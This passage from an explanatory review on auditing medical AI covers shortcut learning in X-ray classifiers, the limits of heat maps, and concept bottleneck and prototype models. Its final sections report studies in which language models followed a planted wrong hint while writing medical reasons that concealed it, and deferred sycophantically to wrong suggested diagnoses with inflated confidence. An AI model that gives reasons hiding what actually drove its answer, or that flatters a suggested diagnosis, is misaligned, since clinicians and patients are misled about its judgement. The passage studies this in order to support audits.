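2. The program adds random noise to the grid. More noise allows a bigger change, while less noise preserves more of the patient's anatomy.
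3. A network that has learned from X-rays and reports at a Boston hospital removes the noise, guided by an instruction such as "left upper lobe mass".
4. A decoder turns the result back into an X-ray.

A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited X-rays, made from 100 normal ones, without knowing which finding each edit was meant to show. They considered 93% of the edits realistic. For six of the eight findings, the intended finding was visible in most edits, ranging from 89% for pneumonia to 99% for hernia and lung mass. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which were visible in only 76% and 70% of their edits.

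The edits also contained findings that nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the X-rays with added oedema (fluid in the lungs). That makes medical sense, because heart disease is a common cause of oedema, but an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the edits for each of the other findings.

#### What the edits showed about four classifiers

Cooke and colleagues tested four publicly available classifiers. Two came from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained only on NIH X-rays and the other on four collections. The other two, ElixrB and Ark+, are general-purpose foundation models for chest X-rays. According to Cooke, Jung and colleagues' 2025 preprint of *RoentMod*, ElixrB's training data included about 650,000 private X-rays from India and Illinois.

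The researchers added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and measured how each classifier's scores changed for the other findings. They expressed each score as a percentile among that classifier's predictions for all patients. All four classifiers' scores rose for findings that the researchers had not added. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose most, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. The classifiers seem to have learned that patients with one abnormality often have others.

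The size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the increase in scores for an enlarged heart is correct, because many of the edited X-rays did show an enlarged heart. Percentiles can also exaggerate the effect. A normal X-ray starts near the bottom of the ranking, so a tiny increase in probability can move it past thousands of others without reaching a threshold for action.

Cooke and colleagues compared edited X-rays with untouched ones, so a classifier might react to traces of the editing. A better control would be an X-ray that had gone through the same program without gaining a finding. Both foundation models tended to report oedema whatever the researchers added, which such traces could cause. The researchers acknowledge that the edits may include changes too subtle for human readers to notice.

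#### What retraining changed

The researchers then trained a new classifier on X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients and 136,000 synthetic images, in which the same chest appeared with different findings. An added mass might raise the chance of some other finding, so they labelled the unrequested findings with the frequencies that the two readers had observed. These are the AUCs of the existing NIH classifier and the new one, at NIH and on a Spanish collection that neither had trained on:

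| Finding | NIH, existing | NIH, new | Spain, existing | Spain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

For every finding except hernia, the gains in Spain were small, and Ark+, with its larger training collections, still performed better there. The existing classifier also came from another group, so other training choices may explain some of the difference.

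In the editing test, the new classifier mostly stopped raising its scores for unrelated findings. But it tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, because each synthetic X-ray had only one requested finding. That could be dangerous for very ill patients, who often have several. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding more than one finding to the same image. After any repair, an auditor should repeat the split by signal and look for scores that are too high or too low.

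### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Most of these tests start with a suspected signal. Several studies from 2026 try to find shortcuts with less guidance.

Hospitals don't record every property of an image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that splitting patients by recorded attributes misses failures that depend on how the image was made. Grouping images by the network's internal representation can miss them too, because training tends to make the network discard such differences. The study instead analyses the image's frequencies, or its mix of coarse and fine detail.

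*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) looks for several shortcuts in the same classifier. It compares the image regions the classifier uses with those used by two other networks, one that predicts a suspected attribute, such as sex, and one that predicts the diagnosis but is trained on data balanced for that attribute. Regions shared by the classifier and the first network may contain a shortcut if the second network doesn't explain them. A program then groups images with similar patterns, and some groups contain a large share of the classifier's errors. The auditor doesn't need to know where in the image the shortcut is, but still has to name the attribute.

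An older method, SpRAy, needs no attribute and sorts heat maps into clusters for a person to inspect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that it worked poorly on complex signals and when very few images lacked the shortcut. Such images are often scarce in medicine, where untreated patients may be rare in the data. Delzer and Bender also found that this scarcity kept developers from reliably choosing between methods of correcting the classifier.

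Fel and colleagues automated more of the search. They separated a chest X-ray network's internal activity into many features and had a language model judge which ones looked irrelevant to the diagnosis, without giving it any labels for chest drains. Training the network not to rely on those features raised accuracy in the worst-performing group to about the highest level possible. The method requires access to the network's internals, and a language model may fail to recognise a signal that no doctor has described.

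The last three studies mostly used shortcuts that researchers already knew about or had created, so it is unclear how often these methods would find a new one. Looking at the images is much simpler. DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the X-rays in each of their four collections, and the four averages showed visible differences in the markers and borders. An auditor can do the same for each hospital, scanner and department before testing the classifier.

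## What heat maps show about an image classifier

A heat map is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image contributed to a prediction, according to an explanation method. Grad-CAM is one of the standard methods for chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on COVID-19 X-rays after heat maps suggested that their classifiers used the letters to make predictions.

### How Grad-CAM builds a map

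Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of grids called feature maps. A feature map responds to some visual pattern, and each of its cells records how strongly that pattern appears in one part of the image. The last of these layers responds to the most complex patterns but has small grids, such as 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM uses that layer as follows:

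1. The network processes the image and gives a score yᶜ to one finding c, such as pneumonia.
2. For each feature map Aᵏ, the program calculates how much the score would change if each cell increased slightly. The average over the Z cells is the feature map's weight: αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
3. The program multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero: Lᶜ = max(0, Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)
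4. It stretches this grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Here is an invented pneumonia network with two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to haze and has a weight of 2, and the other responds to sharp edges and has a weight of −1:

| Part of the image | Haze | Sharp edges | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
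| Lower left | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What a bright region means

The lower left is brightest, so most of the evidence for pneumonia came from there. But the heat map would look the same if the first feature map responded to printed letters instead of haze, because adding the feature maps together removes the information about which pattern was present. A bright region therefore shows where the evidence came from, but not which pattern the network detected there or why that pattern counted towards the diagnosis.

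Dark regions are ambiguous too. In the example, the upper left contains evidence against pneumonia and the lower right contains no evidence either way, yet both are dark. Brightness also doesn't measure the classifier's confidence, because software often rescales each map to its own maximum, so a finding with a probability of 5% can look as bright as one with 95%.

The maps are also coarse. On a chest X-ray 40 cm wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid is almost 3 cm across, so a drain and the edge of a collapsed lung can fall in the same cell.

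A slower but more direct method is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared this method with Grad-CAM on 2,510 everyday photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods they tested, but its maps are a poor substitute for covering the region.

### Scrambling the weights

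A heat map can help an auditor only if it depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and by training networks on randomly shuffled labels. Maps that depend on what the network has learned should change in both cases.

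Grad-CAM maps changed when the classifier's weights were randomized, so the method passed the test. Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly the score reacts to each pixel, also passed. Guided Backpropagation, which traces only positive signals back to the pixels, failed because its maps barely changed. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier.

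Integrated Gradients, which did well on medical records in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, had a mixed result. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, the positive and negative values in its maps no longer matched the originals, but the maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. The outline remained because the method multiplies each pixel's effect by the pixel's own value. Someone judging the maps by eye could have mistaken them for real explanations.

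### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers can also test whether the bright region matches where radiologists see the disease. The CheXlocalize dataset contains outlines of ten findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), two radiologists drew the reference outlines and three others marked the same X-rays separately, so researchers can compare heat maps with human performance.

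High agreement can be misleading, because many findings tend to appear in the same part of the chest. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, therefore drew a box around the largest bright region in each map and compared it with boxes of the same size in other positions: shifted, random or at the centre of the image. A box counted as correct if at least 10% of its area overlapped the radiologists' box. The table compares Grad-CAM with the best alternative position for each finding:

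| X-rays | Grad-CAM correct | Moved box correct | Findings where Grad-CAM was reliably better |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 55% | 41% | 3 of 7 |
| Stanford | 60% | 61% | 2 of 8 |

The last column leaves out findings that a moved box already located almost perfectly, such as an enlarged heart at NIH, since the heart is always in roughly the same place. Radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison, so the task is possible.

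The localisation test can't distinguish a bad map from a bad classifier. If a classifier relies on a marker in the corner of an image, an accurate heat map will highlight the corner and fail the test. Qiu also built a new map by combining the classifier's map with one from a separate network that had never received diagnostic labels. The new map's boxes matched the radiologists' better than Grad-CAM's did, but when Qiu covered parts of the images, the new map was the worst at showing what affected the classifier's score.

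### Planting a shortcut

For an audit, the most relevant test is whether a heat map reveals a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted the shortcut as learned if adding the tag to other children's X-rays changed the prediction to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time.

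They tested four kinds of heat map, though not Grad-CAM. On images with a tag, they measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

| Images | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

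The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network did not use it as when it did, and for dogs they highlighted it slightly more when it was not used. A highlighted marker is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the shortcut when it was a blurred background.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, the gradient maps of the two networks had a similarity of 0.37, which counts as weak, so the shortcut may have left some trace in the maps. But a hospital has no shortcut-free copy of its classifier for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare models with and without a shortcut and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all, but a hospital would still lack the shortcut-free model.

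Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with heat maps. The medians were the same among people who had been warned about possible shortcuts. The heat maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only in the group that was warned and also shown how much the classifier relied on named concepts, including the shortcut.

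### A test at three hospital sources

Heat maps might still help by warning staff that a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), using two networks trained on NIH X-rays. One was convolutional, and the other was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them to one another.

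The researchers tested both networks on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each combination of an X-ray and a finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

The maps often highlighted the wrong place. For 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline at a rate of 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The rate for points chosen by radiologists was 88.8%. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's rate was 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi and 96.4% for an enlarged heart at NIH, though the NIH rate is less impressive given Qiu's result.

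To test the maps as a warning signal, the researchers calculated how strongly each one concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

E is the chest region's share of the heat divided by its share of the image. If the region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, E is 1.5. A value of 1 means that the heat is no more concentrated there than elsewhere. If a plausible map were a sign of a correct prediction, E would be higher for correct flags than for false alarms.

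The table shows how well different scores separated correct flags from false alarms, measured by AUC, the probability that a random correct flag scores above a random false alarm. Confidence combines how far the prediction was above the threshold with how little it changed when the X-ray was mirrored. The researchers chose the scores' weights using a separate half of the NIH test patients.

| Network and source | Heat map alone | Confidence | Confidence and heat map |
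|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Adding heat maps to the networks' own confidence barely improved error detection. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in any row. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding the maps made error detection worse because the weight learned at NIH had the wrong sign there. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change.

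Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of findings. Within individual findings, the convolutional network's maps did little better than chance, with median AUCs of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. But a hospital that applies one rule to all findings would still get the worse result. Recalculating the weights with local labels didn't clearly improve the detection of false alarms anywhere, but it raised the AUC for missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four comparisons at the new hospitals.

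The structure of the convolutional network helps explain why the maps added so little. The network averages its last feature maps and takes a weighted sum to get the score, so the cells of the Grad-CAM map, before negative totals are set to zero, add up to the score minus a constant. In the invented example, the sum is −3 + 2 + 5 + 0 = 4. The map therefore adds no evidence beyond what produced the score. It can show where that evidence lies, but the evidence for a false alarm usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct one.

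Both networks passed the randomisation test. After the researchers scrambled the final layer, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. A map can therefore depend on what a network has learned without being useful for detecting its errors.

However, E is a crude measure that ignores whether the heat is in the correct lung. A radiologist might notice this, but no radiologists used the maps in this study. The NIH labels came from written reports, so some apparent false alarms were probably real findings. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using labelled cases from a new hospital to reset the thresholds instead. With the NIH threshold, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 1% at Stanford, although its AUC there was still 0.83.

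### Comparing many maps

Heat maps are more useful when an auditor looks for a pattern across many images. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs. The maps repeatedly highlighted faces and hair, which made it easy to recognise that the network was using gender as a shortcut. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new photographs rose from 82% to 90%.

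Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed a way to measure such patterns, called OSCAR. To test whether a classifier for fluid around the lung uses the patient's sex as a shortcut, it works like this:

1. As in Achara's later search for several shortcuts, the auditor trains two more networks: one predicts sex, and the other predicts fluid but learns from data balanced by sex.
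2. A program makes a heat map for every test image with each of the three networks, divides the maps into squares, and ranks the squares by brightness.
3. For each network, it takes the median rank of each square across all images.
4. It uses the balanced network's ranks to predict those of the other two, and keeps only the differences from these predictions.
5. It calculates the correlation between the two sets of differences. A high value means that the classifier departs from the balanced network in the same places as the network that predicts sex.

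Suppose a square over the breast ranks 40th for the balanced network, 10th for the classifier and 5th for the sex network. The classifier and the sex network both give the square more weight than the balanced network does, so it probably raises the correlation. The program can also map how much each square contributes.

The researchers created a strong shortcut by choosing training X-rays in which nearly all the women had fluid and nearly all the men did not. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the images. In a similar test with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. As they added more exceptions to the X-ray training data, the correlation fell towards zero.

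By contrast, a simple model could predict sex from the internal activity of one of the X-ray networks almost equally well when the shortcut was strong (AUC 0.92) and when the data were balanced (AUC 0.91). OSCAR therefore comes closer to measuring whether a network uses information about sex than a test of whether the network encodes it.

OSCAR works best when the shortcut has a clear location. In photographs of faces, reducing the influence of the squares it had identified raised one network's accuracy in its worst-performing group from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, that accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% for the same type of network and fell slightly for another. The signs of sex in an X-ray, such as the shadow of breast tissue, may be spread over too much of the image for the method to work well.

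OSCAR also requires labels for the suspected attribute and images in which the same organ appears in roughly the same place. It can miss a shortcut that affects only a small group of patients.

### One map and a thousand maps

A heat map shows roughly where in the image the evidence for one prediction lies. If the brightest region is over a marker or a shoulder, an auditor has reason to cover that part of the image and run the classifier again. Even when the brightest region is over the lung, the prediction may be wrong, and the classifier may be using a chest drain or grain from the scanner rather than signs of disease.

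With a thousand maps, the auditor can count how often a suspicious region is brightest and test whether it matters. Suppose the brightest point lies on the corner marker in 300 of 1,000 flagged X-rays. The auditor covers the marker in those 300, then repeats the test covering a background patch of the same size instead. If covering the marker removes 240 flags and covering the other patch removes only 10, the classifier relies on the marker. If each removes about 10, the marker probably matters little, even though it is the brightest point on those maps.

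## Models that name findings, show similar cases or write out their reasons

A heat map doesn't show what the network detected in the bright region. Some developers therefore build models that also produce something a clinician can recognise, such as a list of findings, similar cases from the training data, or reasons in plain English.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes a diagnosis in two stages:

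ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, and g is a neural network that scores each of several named findings. The list of scores is ĉ, and f is a smaller model that turns it into the diagnosis ŷ. Because f never receives the image, it can base the diagnosis only on these scores. The training images need labels for the findings as well as for the diagnosis.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained two-stage models on 36,369 knee X-rays. The first stage scored ten findings, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the second used those scores to compute a severity grade for osteoarthritis, from 0 to 3. The typical error was 0.418 for the best versions and 0.441 for a network that went straight from the image to the grade. Knees are a favourable case, because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. For a disease with signs that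 nobody has named, a model limited to named findings would discard useful information.

#### Correcting a finding

A clinician who disagrees with a finding can overwrite its score, and f then recalculates the diagnosis. Take an invented model for breast ultrasound with two findings, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent:

log-odds of cancer = −1 + 2 × (irregular margin) + 2 × (taller than wide)

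Suppose a malignant mass has an irregular margin and is wider than it is tall, and the network gets both findings wrong:

| Correction | Irregular margin | Taller than wide | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Margin only | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Shape only | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 73% |

The two mistakes cancel out, so a clinician who notices only the wrong shape makes the prediction worse by correcting it.

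Corrections can help a lot on average. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the scores with the radiologists' recorded findings, the typical error for knees fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The gain was smaller when f was a plain weighted sum, the easiest form to interpret, and the researchers could not explain why. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), correcting every wrong finding raised the diagnostic AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.011 for breast masses. In both studies a computer supplied the right values, so no clinician had to notice which findings were wrong.

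Some developers train models specifically to avoid harmful corrections. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show why a low rate of harm can be a poor sign. They split the effect of corrections on the average mismatch between prediction and diagnosis into two parts:

mismatch after correction = mismatch before + harm − useful gain

A model that ignores all corrections avoids any harm from them but also gains nothing. The researchers tested this trade-off by comparing two training methods on three collections of breast ultrasound images, for which specialists had labelled six groups of findings. One method minimised the average mismatch over the possible corrections, and the other minimised the worst mismatch. To isolate the response to corrections, the researchers gave both models the same starting predictions. In all 21 comparisons, the worst-case method reduced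 the benefit of corrections by more than it reduced their harm, so its corrected predictions were worse. An auditor who asks a vendor about harmful corrections should therefore also ask about useful ones.

#### Leakage through the scores

The score a model gives a finding can contain information about more than that finding. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as information in a score about the diagnosis beyond what the finding itself provides. A score can also leak information about other findings.

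Suppose two breast masses both have irregular margins. The network has learned to score the malignant one 0.9 for this finding and the benign one 0.7, and the second stage computes the log-odds of cancer as −16 + 20 × score. The probabilities of cancer are then 88% and 12%, but a screen could display "irregular margin: yes" for both. The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 could come from anything in the image, including a mark left by the scanner. If a clinician confirms the benign mass's irregular margin by setting the score to 1, its probability of cancer rises from 12% to 98%.

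The training scheme affects how easily this happens. Koh and colleagues trained some models in two separate steps, with f learning from the radiologists' findings, so f could not learn a meaning for the decimals. When they trained both stages together, g could adjust its scores to improve f's predictions. In one such model, which gave little weight to predicting the findings accurately, replacing the scores with the true findings slightly increased the error.

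*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two tests for leakage and applies them to everyday photographs. In the first, the developer shuffles the finding labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or its class, so a model that relies on the findings should do no better than chance. One established design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its second stage used class information contained in the exact finding scores. In the second test, the auditor replaces all of a model's scores with the true findings. A drop in accuracy suggests that the second stage was using information other than the findings, though it can also mean that the second stage had adapted to the first stage's usual mistakes.

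Some developers add a direct path from the image to the diagnosis to make up for findings missing from the list. Correcting a finding then affects only part of the prediction, and the direct path can carry any information in the image.

An auditor can compare each finding with radiologists' readings and check the second stage against medical knowledge. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) helps with the second check by providing a table in which radiologists rated the link between each finding and each disease as strong, weak or absent. But the first stage is a black box. If it reports bone spurs because of a hospital's marker, the rest of the calculation will look reasonable. To detect this, the auditor has to cover or swap the marker, as with any image classifier, and see whether the score for bone spurs changes.

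### Prototype models

A prototype model compares parts of a new image with parts of stored training images. The best-documented medical example is IAIA-BL, which Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) describe in *IAIA-BL*. It receives a section of a mammogram in which someone has already marked a mass. It classifies the mass's margin as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (with radiating spikes), then uses the result to estimate the probability of cancer:

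1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers.
2. The program compares every cell with 11 prototypes, each of which is the description of a cell from a real training image. It calculates the squared distance d between the two descriptions and converts it into a similarity, ln((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 10 gives about 0.1.
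3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
4. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of margin.
5. A second weighted sum turns the three margin scores into a score for cancer: −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated.

A radiologist can look at the stored example beside the matching part of the new mammogram and judge whether they are alike. The last step is as easy to check as a point score, but its negative weight for indistinct margins is odd. Barnett and colleagues regard that weight as expected, while a later paper on the same model describes such margins as moderately raising the risk. The three scores probably rise and fall together, in which case no weight can be interpreted alone.

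The researchers first tried an existing prototype design, which was accurate but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. They therefore had a radiologist outline the relevant part of the margin on 30 images and penalised the network for finding matches elsewhere. On 78 test images from Duke University, the new model's AUC for margins was 0.951, compared with 0.947 for a black box. For cancer it was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the black box and 0.91 for Duke's radiologists.

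Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested the same model on mammograms from Emory University and from the software company iCAD:

| Measure | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margins, IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| AUC for margins, black box | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Share of IAIA-BL's strongest matches inside the marked region | 94% | 100% | 92% |

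The model still found its matches in the right place but often identified the wrong margin. Some of the drop may be due to the labels, since one radiologist labelled all the Duke images and several labelled the others. The 100% figure is also inflated, because Emory's radiologists drew looser boxes around the masses.

False alarms were a more serious problem. With a threshold chosen at Duke, IAIA-BL flagged 65 of Emory's 76 benign images as malignant, while the black box flagged 43. Each model missed one of the 27 cancers. Being able to read IAIA-BL let the researchers rule out the image background as the cause of the false alarms, but it did not make the model work at another hospital.

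#### Similar to whom?

The distance in step 2 measures how similar two lists of 512 numbers are. The network learned to produce numbers that help separate the margin types, and these may reflect brightness, grain or sharpness as well as shape. The numbers for one cell also depend on the surrounding image, so the small patch on the screen may not include everything that the network compared.

For *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (2025), Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues asked two radiologists to judge a similar model for breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. One radiologist found the model's similarity judgements acceptable in 14 of 22 cases, and the other in 10. They rated the benign prototypes higher than the malignant ones. One considered two of the five malignant prototypes clinically meaningful,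 and the other none. One radiologist suggested that the computer "probably reads in a different grayscale". The training data were limited and partly mislabelled, so a better dataset might produce better prototypes, but it would not ensure that the network compares images as a doctor does.

Named inputs remove part of this problem. The model in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025) divides each laboratory value into ranges and compares small groups of these ranges, such as a high inflammation marker and a fever, with groups from real patients' records. A clinician can read what is in each group. However, the model still measures similarity with numbers a network has learned, so two groups it treats as similar may look unrelated to a doctor.

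An auditor can verify which stored cases contributed to any prototype model's prediction and how much, but it is harder to establish why the network treats two patches as similar. To test this, the auditor can edit one property at a time, for example by brightening the patch without changing its outline. If the patch's similarity to a spiculated prototype then drops sharply, the match depended on more than the spikes.

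### Language models that explain their diagnosis

A language model can read a description of a patient and return a diagnosis with several paragraphs of reasons. If a language model writes rules for a separate program, the program has to follow them, but nothing similar guarantees that the model's own diagnosis follows from the reasons it gives. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate these models, and notes that reasons can be correct and complete without having caused the answer.

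Researchers test faithfulness by changing the case and asking again. Suppose a model diagnoses a blood clot in the lung and cites the patient's swollen calf. The auditor deletes the calf from the description and submits the case in a new conversation. In a second test, the auditor restores the calf and adds a misleading hint, such as a colleague's guess that the patient has pneumonia. The auditor has to look at the answer and the reasons together:

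| Change to the case | New answer | New reasons | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calf deleted | Different | No longer mention the calf | The calf probably mattered |
| Calf deleted | Same | Rely on other facts | The other facts may be enough |
| Calf deleted | Same | Still mention the calf | The reasons do not match the case |
| Hint added | Pneumonia | Mention the hint | The hint mattered, and the reader can see it |
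| Hint added | Pneumonia | Omit the hint | The reasons hide an influence |

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits the parts of an image that a model cites in its explanation. An unchanged answer passes the test if the remaining evidence is sufficient and the new explanation no longer cites what was removed.

#### Removing facts

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered between 86% and 92% correctly. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. When the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

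The other 90% of the steps may still be faithful, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis and a doctor could answer correctly without one of them. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an even lower figure for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6-R. Across 486 medical questions, removing any one step of its reasoning changed the answer less than 2% of the time. The model may have reached its answer without needing the steps, or the remaining steps may have been enough.

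Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found a higher rate in six models, most of them small or older. On 150 exam questions, removing a medical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones. The researchers take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

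A simpler explanation is that the models' answers varied more on the questions they got wrong. When the researchers repeated questions unchanged, the models gave a consistent answer in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. If a model's answers vary, its answer will sometimes change by chance after a concept is removed, and the study would count that concept as a cause. This would also explain why concepts seemed to matter more on questions with less consistent answers.

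#### Adding a misleading hint

Hints avoid the problem of redundant clues, because a wrong hint gives the model no medical reason to change its answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct:

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
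| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The hint was blunt, so it is not surprising that models trained to follow instructions accepted it. The last column matters more for an audit. Someone reading ChatGPT-5's or Gemini's reasons would have found a medical argument for the wrong diagnosis and no sign that it came from the hint. Claude mentioned the hint more often than they did but was no more resistant to it. The researchers searched for these mentions with a keyword program, which may have missed some subtle ones.

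A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter is a more realistic hint. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five language models on dental and jaw cases. Suggesting a wrong diagnosis lowered every model's accuracy, and attributing the suggestion to a specialist lowered it further, to 35.5% for the five models together. The models' stated confidence was on average 41 percentage points higher than their accuracy and was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a doctor could not have used it to tell which diagnoses to doubt.

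#### Testing a model before use

An auditor can check that each fact in a model's written explanation is in the patient's record and that the medical argument is sound. These checks don't show what produced the model's answer, and the auditor can test only for influences that someone has thought of. The patient's insurance status or the style of the referral letter might affect the answer without appearing in the explanation.

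Pairs of cases that differ in one fact but have different correct diagnoses are more informative than deletions, because a model that gives the same diagnosis for both must be wrong about at least one. *A rubric landscape* lists one such benchmark, MamaBench, which covers a single specialty. A hospital could ask its own doctors to write pairs like these.

Each version of a case also needs several runs, to separate the effect of the change from chance. If a model diagnoses a clot in 9 of 10 runs with the swollen calf and 8 of 10 without it, the swelling has no clear effect, but if the count falls to 2 of 10, the swelling probably matters. All the language models in these studies have successors, so the hospital has to test the version it will use and repeat the tests after each update.

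## Whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong diagnosis

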